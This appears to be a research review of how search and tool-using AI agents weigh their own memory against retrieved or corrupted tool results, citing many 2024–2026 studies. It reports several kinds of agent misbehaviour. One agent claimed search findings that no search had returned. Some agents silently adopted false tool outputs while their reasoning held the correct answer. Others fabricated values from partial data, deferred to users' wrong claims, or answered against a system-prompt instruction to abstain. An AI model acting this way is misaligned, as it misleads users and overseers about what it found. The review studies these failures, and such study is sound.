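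These rates overstate how often a user would get a correct answer from a model's memory, because they count the best of four answers and a user gets only one. They are still high enough to be a problem for anyone measuring search. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) decided against using a DeepSeek model to write its agents' final answers because that model got 36.65% of the test questions right without any documents. It used Qwen3-32B instead, which got 18.58% right without documents.

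Agents can also rely on memory and not search at all. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with events that happened after the models' training data ended. One request asked for veteran British computer scientists who might write a foreword to a book. Tony Hoare would have been an obvious choice, but he died in March 2026. The researchers kept a request only if the model named the person every time with search switched off. They also asked each agent directly whether the person was alive.

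At high reasoning effort, nearly every agent answered the direct question correctly at least 96.5% of the time. When the request did not mention the person, accuracy fell by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort. The drop was smaller for officials who had left their posts, at 15.0 and 18.7 points respectively.

In 13 of 15 configurations, more than three-quarters of the failures on requests involving someone who had died came from agents that never checked whether the person was still alive. Claude Opus 4.7 did not search on 23% of these requests, even at high effort. GPT-5.4 did not search on 58.5% of them at low effort, but at high effort it searched on 97.5% and did better than any other model.

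### Queries that begin as guesses

*LiveBrowseComp* also traced the key information in each query to where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agent used that evidence within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

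Agents may have ignored less than the two-thirds of documents these figures suggest, because an agent may have no reason to mention a document again when a later search returns it a second time. A query from the model's own reasoning can also be a good use of memory rather than a guess at the answer, as when a model remembers which journal covers a subject and searches there. Queries that contain the suspected answer are a problem because a search engine will usually return pages that mention it.

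### Search without the supporting documents

The remaining test used *BrowseComp-Plus*, which pairs questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and labels the ones that support each answer. The researchers removed the supporting documents and let the agents search the rest. The average pass rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when the same six models answered without tools. MiniMax M2.5, which had the highest pass rate without tools, passed 8.0% of the questions with search. Kimi K2.6 fell from about a quarter without tools to 2.3% with search.

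*LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", in which agents guess from memory, search for confirmation, and struggle when they find none. But an agent that relied on memory regardless of its search results would have scored about as well as it did without tools. With search, these agents missed most of the questions they could answer correctly from memory, so memory seldom decided their answers, whatever role it played in their searches.

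The instructions also differed. The prompt without tools told models to make an educated guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check their sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Some of the 20-point drop may therefore come from agents declining to guess. The paper reports only how many questions the agents got right, so an agent that said it had found nothing counts the same as one that gave a wrong answer based on a misleading page.

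Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that agents rarely answer these questions from memory alone. On 366 questions, some of their six agents retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Memory may still have helped the successful agents choose their queries. How often agents can answer from memory also depends on the question set. When every relevant document was false, the agents in *DeepStress* (2026) still answered many questions from the older set HotpotQA correctly, but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus.

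To keep models from answering from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Individual models' scores fell by 14 to 36 points (the paper's summary says 25 to 40), although people found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. DeepSeek v3.2 lost the least and rose from last place to sixth, so a model's rank on BrowseComp partly reflects what it already knew.

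### A search tool that can refuse

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none is any good, so a failed search can look like a successful one. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested a tool that reports failure. They used 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and a Wikipedia index with the passages that contained the answers removed. In one condition, the tool returned the best of the remaining passages. In another, it returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The agents could answer "unknown", and any correct answer had to come from memory.

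The table shows how the runs ended, as percentages averaged over the two question sets.

| Model | "Unknown" with ordinary tool | "Unknown" after refusal | Correct from memory after refusal | Wrong after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 11 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 33 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 45 | 47 |
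| Search-R1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 94 |

The refusal worked almost perfectly on the Qwen models and hardly at all on the two newest Claude models, which mostly answered from memory. Haiku's average combines very different abstention rates, 34% on Natural Questions and 80% on HotpotQA. Sonnet's figures add up to only 76%, apparently because the other runs ended without a usable answer. The researchers scored answers by matching text, which can miss a correct answer in unexpected wording, so the error rates are upper limits. An audit found the abstention counts reliable.

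The placement of an instruction to abstain also mattered. When the refusal message suggested answering "unknown", Haiku abstained 81% of the time, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 averaged 6%. With the ordinary tool and a similar instruction in the system prompt, the average for Sonnet and Opus rose to 17%. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions in tool results as information rather than as commands it must follow. This could explain why the two models abstained more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, though the experiment did not test it. Even then, Sonnet and Opus gave an unsupported answer in 61% to 73% of runs, depending on the model and question set.

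The Claude models' queries also suggested that the models were relying on memory. As a precaution, the researchers filtered out any remaining passage that contained the right answer. The filter removed at least one passage in 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% of Qwen's. Chandradevan and colleagues explain that Claude often searches for the answer it already suspects.

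Search-R1, an older model trained to search, also misreported what its searches returned. In 72% of its wrong runs after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." An overseer who read only that sentence would think the search had succeeded.

### Replaying a model's own mistake

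The agents in the refusal experiment had no evidence against their memories. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) showed models evidence that their memories were wrong. They had four open-weight models answer BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents and kept the wrong answers. They then put each model's wrong answer back into the conversation, along with passages containing the right one. The search tool was off, so the model only had to read the passages.

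In one version, the wrong answer appeared as the model's own earlier statement, "The answer is" followed by a name. In another, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy for each version, in percentage points, relative to the same passages with no earlier answer in the conversation. The results cover 709 questions in total, and each model had its own subset.

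| Model | Model had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Without the reminder, Nemotron got 73.2% of its questions right and the other three models got more than 90%. Each model had answered all of its questions wrong from memory, so a mistaken memory did little harm by itself once the right passage was in the context. Having the mistake written in the conversation caused the harm, and it had a similar effect on several models in the laboratory tests where memory and passages conflicted.

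Models also lost accuracy in different ways. When the user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron repeated it in 49.1% of its replies. gpt-oss lost 67 answers that it had got right without the user's claim. It abstained on 34 of those questions and gave the user's answer on 19. Some of those abstentions may be refusals to confirm the claim. The insisting version changes the speaker, the wording and the request together, so the larger losses cannot be attributed to social pressure alone.

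#### Finding, opening, correcting and finishing

Pagadala and colleagues then gave Qwen3.5 and Nemotron a search tool and intervened at successive points in the search, using 25 questions for one model and 26 for the other. When the agents searched unaided, the right page appeared in their results in 31% to 44% of runs, depending on the model and on whether the conversation contained a wrong guess, but they opened a decisive source in only 8% to 32%. Placing the right page first made it visible in every run, but the agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half, so better ranking alone would not have gotten the text to the model in most runs.

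Next, the researchers put the decisive passage into the context. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with supplying an irrelevant passage. Nemotron could then usually correct itself, and was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer. But in 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned nothing, even though the passage had been in its context from the start.

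Agents can also repeat a wrong guess because of failures at different steps of the search. In a larger set of runs, Qwen3.5 repeated a wrong guess on 10 of 100 questions. The right page had appeared in its results for eight of those, but it had opened the page for only three. Nemotron repeated its wrong guess on 21 questions, and the right page had not appeared in its results for any of them. Someone who saw only the final answers might blame both models' errors on relying on memory, even though Nemotron had never found the page that would have corrected it.

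### A hypothesis planted by the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used invented facts so that agents could not answer from memory. They built small collections of documents about fictional people and asked questions such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In the main comparison, the user also stated a mistaken belief that a particular person was the author and asked the agent to check.

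This mild suggestion lowered the accuracy of six of the nine models compared, by 15 to 44 points. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Because the researchers knew which documents supported which person, they could see where each search went wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna often found no opposing documents. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of runs in which it found any opposing document fell by 55.5 points. Qwen3-Next usually found such documents but often didn't open them. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 generally opened them but still gave more wrong answers than they did without the suggestion.

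Luna's queries may have an innocent explanation. The user had asked it to check a name, so it searched for the name, and a tool that ranks documents by matching words returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from this effect of the wording.

An agent that adopts a user's suggestion may be showing confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It may also trust the user as a source, or it may be sycophantic and say what the user seems to want. The results fit all three explanations. Trusting the user is often reasonable, and correct suggestions generally improved the agents' accuracy. When agents stated a first hypothesis of their own instead, the effects were smaller, and the only detectable one was an improvement for GLM-5. That might suggest that the user's authority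 matters more than the hypothesis, but the agents' own guesses also differed in content and were sometimes right.

A cleaner comparison would put the same sentence in the user's turn and in the agent's. Pagadala and colleagues included such a pair in some of their search runs, but the losses under insistence come from versions that also differ in other ways. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu held the content fixed and gave agents a record of ten earlier steps down a dead end. Qwen3-Next changed its strategy in 23.5% of runs after this record, compared with 87% after an equally long neutral one. Describing the work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference for any of the ten models. The agents seem to have followed the text in their context regardless of whose work it described.

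Opening the right documents did not guarantee the right answer. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy rose by 23 to 40 points for four models. MiniMax opened more of the opposing documents after the same instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### When memory is the right source

It is fair to object that an agent with an accurate memory should use it. An agent should follow the more accurate source when it searches, just as it should when it uses a calculator. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and Shi, 2026) found that when a model's answers with and without retrieved passages disagreed, each was better on some questions. Guessing from memory and then checking is also often sensible, since confirming a candidate answer can take one search and discovering it might take thirty. This shortcut spoils a benchmark meant to measure search,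 but a user has little reason to mind it if the check could have changed the agent's answer.

The refusal experiment allows a rough test of the objection. The tool had nothing to offer, so the agent could only answer from memory or say "unknown". Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, "unknown" is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c. If the agent is right with probability p, answering pays on average when

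p > c(1 − p)

or, equivalently, when c is less than p / (1 − p). After a refusal, Opus 5.5 was right in about 49% of the answers it gave and Sonnet 5.5 in about 45%, so the break-even values of c are 0.96 and 0.82. The true values are probably a little higher, because the scoring missed some correct answers. Answering every time was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer did no more harm than a right one did good. That may be true of a pub quiz, but it is not true of a drug dose.

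An agent could do much better by answering only when its memory is likely to be right. When the system prompt told Opus 5.5 to abstain without evidence, it mostly withheld answers that it had right. On Natural Questions, its correct answers fell from 41.6% of runs to 22.2%, while its wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. However, the prompt told it to abstain when it lacked evidence, not when it was unsure. Sonnet 5.5 withheld slightly more wrong answers than right ones. Searching does not necessarily improve an agent's judgement either. A small model that Xuan and colleagues trained to search became more confident in its wrong answers.

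Answering from memory is less risky if the agent says so, because the user can then check the answer before acting. The experiment scored only the short final answer, so it does not show how often the Claude models mentioned that their searches had failed.

#### Which studies can tell the difference

To call a particular use of memory unjustified, a researcher needs to know whether the memory was right and whether the agent could have got better evidence. *BlindToChange* establishes both, since the memory is out of date and the same agent can find the change when asked directly. But it includes only people whose circumstances changed, so it cannot show how often a check would have been wasted. Still, a single search is little effort when the user is about to invite someone to write a foreword.

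Pagadala and colleagues' test with supplied passages also meets both conditions, at the point where the agent answers. The model's memory was wrong, the passages contained the right answer, and the model often gave that answer when nobody reminded it of its mistake, so Nemotron had no good reason when it returned to the mistake. But the test used only questions that the model had got wrong from memory, so a model that always abandoned its memory would look ideal.

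The refusal experiment shows which answers from memory were right, but it gives the agent no better evidence to use instead. The clearest fault it shows is that the agent disobeyed the system prompt by answering when it was asked to say "unknown". *LiveBrowseComp*'s test with missing documents reveals less, because it reports totals and does not track what happens to individual answers from memory during the search. *SynthWorlds* (2025) also uses totals. It measures how much memory adds overall by subtracting a model's score on documents about invented entities from its score on parallel documents about real ones.

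Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds can show how a guess affects a search, but not whether an agent relies on its memory when it should. Testing that would require a mix of questions the agent answers correctly and incorrectly from memory, with supporting documents for only some of each. The researcher could then count how often the agent kept a correct answer after an unsuccessful search, and how often it dropped a wrong one after finding a page with the right answer.

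## Wrong tool results that agents accept

An agent may accept a false tool result and repeat it in its answer, which is the opposite fault from ignoring good evidence and answering from memory. Researchers usually study the acceptance of false results by altering a tool's result before it reaches the agent and checking whether the false content appears in the answer.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test with a broken calculator. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simple equations with a calculator output in which they had changed a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign. The models were usually far less accurate than they were with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it, although GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 handled flipped signs fairly well. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step,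 a warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%, but only from 87% to 89% when the prompt also included worked examples. All five models are now obsolete, and none called a calculator, because the researchers pasted its output into the prompt.

### Fourteen models with corrupted tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model itself called web search, a sub-agent and a code executor.

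In the search task, the agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer before the agents saw them. The false answer could be plausible, unrelated to the question, or invented. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the unrelated answer was "11", taken from another question, and the invented answer was "Teslan Fengrave". The model rewrote the results of later searches in the same run in the same way, so an agent could not normally find the right answer by searching again.

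In the sub-agent task, the agents had to summarise well-known papers, very recent papers and nineteenth-century novels. The sub-agent's summary either replaced a main claim with a false one or was accurate apart from an added false claim.

The code task consisted of 300 single calculations, such as a multiplication or a logarithm. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor

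r = 1 + p/100

and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For the smaller errors, p was between 1 and 100, so the result was at most double or half the true size. For the larger errors, p went up to 10,000.

Adoption is the share of runs in which the agent received the false content and used it in its final answer. Displacement is the same share, but only for questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table shows averages for the 14 models.

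| Tool | False content | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Smaller error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor | Larger error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

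No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the smaller code errors but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the fewest of those search answers, at 41.1%.

Agents evidently check whether a result is plausible, but only crudely. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers almost three times as often as unrelated answers, presumably because a name like "Teslan Fengrave" could at least belong to a chancellor. Among the smaller code errors, they adopted 56.3% of results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted only 13.0% of wrong results for addition, compared with 57.1% for logarithms. A model can often tell the sign or rough size of a sum without calculating it, which is harder to do for a logarithm.

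Yang and colleagues also ran the plausible search test on four frontier models, using 90 of the questions.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the 14, but they still adopted the false answer about half the time. The displacement figures are imprecise (for Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 55%). They also rely on a single attempt without search to establish what each model knew, so some of the "known" answers may have been lucky guesses. The researchers did not test these models with sub-agents or code, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

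### Whether the agents should have known better

An agent can use good judgement and still adopt a false result. If an agent should follow the more accurate source, it should usually follow a code interpreter over its own arithmetic, even when that arithmetic is good. GPT-5.4 Nano solved 93.6% of the calculations on its own. If a real interpreter printed a wrong number once in a thousand runs, the odds would be about 68 to 1 that the interpreter was right when it disagreed with Nano. Yang and colleagues treat displacement, where a false result replaces a correct answer, as the sign of overreliance, but an agent following a sensible policy would also do this in the rare cases where the interpreter was wrong.

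However, the agents had evidence against many of these results, such as a negative sum for two positive numbers, which is impossible. An agent could also have exposed the fault by running a program that prints the number 1. Because the researchers changed every printed number by the same factor, the output would have been a different number. Running the same calculation again would only have repeated the error.

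The results for search show poor judgement more clearly. A sensible agent would defer to search more readily on facts that change quickly, since its memory may be out of date. Overall adoption did rise from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for those that change fast. But when the models could answer correctly by themselves, they gave up their correct answers after searching at almost the same rate, 53.9% for facts that never change and 56.1% for those that change fast. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after searching.

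In a harder task, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report. A false report led the models to abandon 91.9% of the answers they had got right without it. This result shows less than the others because the models had good reason to trust the report over themselves. They were right 99.2% of the time with accurate reports, but only 40.3% of the time without a report. The questions had four options, so some of the correct answers they gave without a report were guesses.

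Errors also build up when a task needs several tools. In 54 problems, agents had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools worked and between 20% and 26% when both returned false results.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the same kind of false content: through a tool call, from the user, or in the prompt under the heading "Context". The table shows average adoption.

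| Content | From a tool | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4 Mini adopted 48.8% of the false numbers when its own program returned them and none when the user supplied them.

The results for search and sub-agents do not show that models trust tools more than people. Yang and colleagues also caution that the three conditions differ in the agent's access to tools and in the structure of the interaction. In the tool condition, the agent had instructions to use the code executor. It wrote a program, could run it several times, and read the number the program printed. When the user supplied the number, the agent had no program to write and may have done the calculation itself. That could explain why the source mattered only for code, since a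 model can redo a multiplication in its reasoning but cannot look up a recent event that way.

When the user's numbers were correct, the models' accuracy was about 97%, compared with about 86% when the same models had no number. So they seem to have used correct numbers to fix their own mistakes while rejecting nearly all the false ones. They could evidently tell many correct numbers from false ones, but they used that ability much less when the number came from their own tool call.

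This result also affects how to read older experiments. *Tools Fail* put the calculator's output in the prompt, which is closer to the "Context" condition than to a real tool call. Someone who repeated that test on current models might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

### Doubts that stay out of the answer

Agents often accept a false result after showing signs that they doubt it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, nearly every model called the code executor more often when its output was false than when it was correct. For runs where the agent adopted a plausible false result or a smaller code error, the researchers also had another model check the final reasoning for statements that something was wrong with the result and for any mention of the correct answer.

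| Model | Code: conflict | Code: correct answer | Search: conflict | Search: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 87.9% | 73.0% | 49.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 96.0% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 14.6% | 8.4% |

The figures for Qwen and GPT are not comparable because Qwen exposes its full reasoning, while OpenAI and Google provide only summaries, which may leave out doubts that the full reasoning contained. The summaries were also often missing: Gemini 3.7 Flash had a readable one in only 5 of the 75 code runs in question.

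The "conflict" label is also broad and covers remarks about rounding or formatting. Mentions of the correct answer are more informative. In almost three-quarters of the code runs in which the smaller Qwen model gave the false number, its reasoning included the correct one. It did not warn the user in any of those 355 runs.

Across search and code, only 4.2% of answers with false content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse, which added one to 53.3% of such answers after a search. Excluding Muse, the overall rate was 1.5%.

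These agents reported the tool's number and left out their own answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did roughly the reverse when it replaced a tool's 492 with its own, correct 491. In both cases, the user could not have known that the agent and the tool disagreed.

The instructions may partly explain this. The prompt told agents to use the code executor and to finish with a line giving the final answer, so an agent could have thought its job was to report whatever the executor printed. But it was free to write a warning above that line, and the search prompt only told agents they had access to the tool.

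The models' internal activity also differed between correct and false results. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three models just after the first code result, using only runs in which the agent later accepted the number. Given one false and one correct result, the classifier ranked the false one as more suspicious at least 99% of the time. This shows that the models contained information distinguishing false results from correct ones, but not that they treated it as a reason for doubt.

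Expressing more doubt doesn't necessarily help an agent reject wrong tool results. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when its first step contained more hedging. Harder questions might cause both the hedging and the failure, but the model could still follow misleading evidence while sounding doubtful.

### Partial data and visible errors

A tool can also mislead an agent by returning data that is accurate but incomplete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, with a fault in one of the tools the agent was expected to call. Some faults were obvious, such as denied permission to read a file. In other cases, the tool returned only part of the data, in its normal format. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of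 32,000, when the correct figure was 48,750.

The researchers sorted the final answers from 2,100 such runs into three groups. Two of the groups are "honest failures", which report the problem or give no result, and "fabrications", which state a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
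| DeepSeek V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

Partial data was the most dangerous fault for every agent, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. To check that the returned content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues varied only that content and kept the tasks and the point of failure fixed. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial data, about 20% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

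That is good evidence that content matters. The researchers also claim that the type of fault matters more than the model. This holds in their data, but the effect is modest. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, compared with 3.8% for the model, so most of the variation had other causes.

"Fabrication" is also a harsh word for some of these answers. An agent that adds up the rows it was sent has invented nothing, but it has assumed that the rows are complete. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". When partial or garbled data reached an agent, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Repeating it would have returned faulty data again, so the agent needed another route to the information, which the researchers had built into every task. (Partial data was also hard for the monitor they built to catch such errors, which a later section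 describes.)

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice faulty tool results. Six models carried out tasks such as trading shares and booking travel. In some runs, Kraishan made one tool call either fail with an error message or return a plausible wrong value, such as a number moved by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing, partly because the simulated systems produce errors of their own. Compared with that baseline, a wrong value raised the rate by 32 percentage points and an error message by about 64.

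The wrong values did little measurable harm to the final outcome, largely because Kraishan introduced the fault only once, let later calls work normally, and kept the underlying records correct. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs with the same fault can differ in whether later calls reveal the error. Yang and colleagues' agents got false answers from every search, so the rates at which they adopted those answers are weak evidence of how an agent would treat one bad page among many good ones.

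It is also unclear how often, in practice, tools return wrong results without an error. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' discussions of 1,774 public tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Of 14,829 reported failures, about 70% produced an explicit error and 13% produced wrong output in a valid form. Developers can only report the failures they notice, so the real share of silent errors is probably higher.

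### When a bad tool is worse than none

A false tool result can be worse for an agent than no result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* measured this by giving agents the same prompt and tools but having the tools return proper evidence, no evidence, or misleading evidence. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, the misleading evidence was paragraphs from the wrong pages. In a small test on mathematics problems, the calculator's results were off by about 10%.

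The table gives accuracy, except for HotpotQA, where the score measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct one. FEVER is a set of claims to verify. The last column is calculated from the other three. If c is the score with proper evidence, n with none and m with misleading evidence, the tool does more harm than good once it misleads the agent on more than this share of questions:

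(c − n) / (c − m)

| Model and task | Proper evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FEVER | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FEVER | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

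Misleading evidence was worse than no evidence in every case. Agents that answered well from memory had lower break-even shares, meaning that fewer misleading results were enough to make a tool harmful overall. Llama could answer almost no HotpotQA questions by itself, so even a very bad search tool would have helped it. GPT-4o did well from memory, so a tool that misled it on more than about a fifth of the questions would have made it worse overall.

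The agents could have received these scores without believing anything false. A paragraph from the wrong page may be true but irrelevant, and an agent that kept looking until it ran out of its eight steps would also score zero. Llama's 3.1% on FEVER is far below what it could have scored by guessing, which suggests that many of its runs ended without a usable verdict. The calculator test is better evidence of misplaced trust because the agent received a specific wrong number, but it involved only 100 problems.

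Agents could recover when the misleading evidence stopped. When only the first search went to a wrong page, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, not far below its 44.8 with proper evidence throughout. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim elsewhere that corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the total damage to the same model. GPT-4o withstood a single bad result much better and failed only when the bad results continued.

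Agents may also overlook signs that a source is unreliable. In *DeepStress*, several open-weight agents answered confidently from pages with obvious warning signs, including the web addresses of known fake news sites. The researchers had kept the facts on these pages correct, so trusting them did no harm in the test, but the agents could not have known that.

### Whether stronger models defer more

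*When the Tool Decides* concludes that stronger models defer to a tool more completely. Its agents sorted research papers into 40 categories, and their tool was a graph neural network that predicts a paper's category from its text and citations. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network 98% to 99% of the time. Among the Qwen2.5 models that could use the tool, agreement rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

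Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopt fewer false results. The table compares models from the same family on plausible but false search answers, summaries with replaced claims, and the smaller code errors.

| Smaller and larger model | Search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B and 235B | 81.9% → 75.7% | 42.2% → 38.6% | 52.2% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B and 235B | 63.1% → 57.7% | 32.5% → 35.5% | 39.4% → 19.2% |
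| Gemma 4 12B and 31B | 78.9% → 66.0% | 61.4% → 22.5% | 21.0% → 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini | 83.4% → 72.0% | 40.5% → 23.9% | 60.4% → 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 81.4% → 77.2% | 54.9% → 28.6% | 54.6% → 58.0% |

The two findings are compatible, partly because they rest on different measures. Agreement with the neural network covers all its answers, right and wrong, whereas adoption counts only false results. A model that became better at using a mostly useful tool would agree with it more often without becoming more likely to accept false results. Disagreeing with the network made the 1.5-billion-parameter model 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network alone, so its disagreement was not useful scepticism.

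The models also differed in how accurate they were without a tool. On its own, Qwen2.5-7B put 16% to 42% of the papers in the right category, depending on how similar the papers were to their neighbours. The network got 30% to 71% right across the same groups, so following it was better on average. The larger models in Yang and colleagues' tests could answer more questions correctly on their own, so they had more reason to reject a tool's output.

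*When the Tool Decides* argues that deferring to the tool hurt performance because the agent ignored better alternatives, and puts the loss at 12 to 22 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. But this figure compares the agent with a perfect choice among several set-ups, including one with a tool the agent did not have, which looked up the categories of neighbouring papers. There is better evidence that the agent deferred blindly: it had access to a score meant to show when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single tool call and never looked at the score.

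Near-total deference may also be specific to Qwen. A Mistral model and an OLMo model, each with about 7 billion parameters, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers. Both would have been more accurate if they had agreed more often. The prompt also told all the agents to consult their tools before answering.

Larger models are not always more resistant to tool faults. Iannillo and colleagues exposed the 20- and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models to a realistic mix of faults, most of them explicit errors. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a greater share of its original score than the smaller one. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

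### Reasoning about what a tool returns

Reasoning before acting gives an agent a chance to notice a bad result. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers did not change. Yang and colleagues likewise found that the Qwen3 models adopted fewer plausible false results in thinking mode.

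Kraishan's results seem to point the other way. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models they were paired with, yet they changed their plan 10.4 points more often. Unstated doubts could explain this. A judge model used what an agent said after the tool result to decide whether the agent had noticed a fault, so the judge could have missed problems that the agent dealt with silently.

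Tools can also weaken the reasoning that might catch their errors. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) studies this with competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. For example, a program might test many values and find the smallest result, but a full solution has to show that no other value could give a smaller one. The paper calls it "tool-induced myopia" when a solution uses such checks in place of the argument. The program's output is correct, but the agent treats it as proof of more than the program tested.

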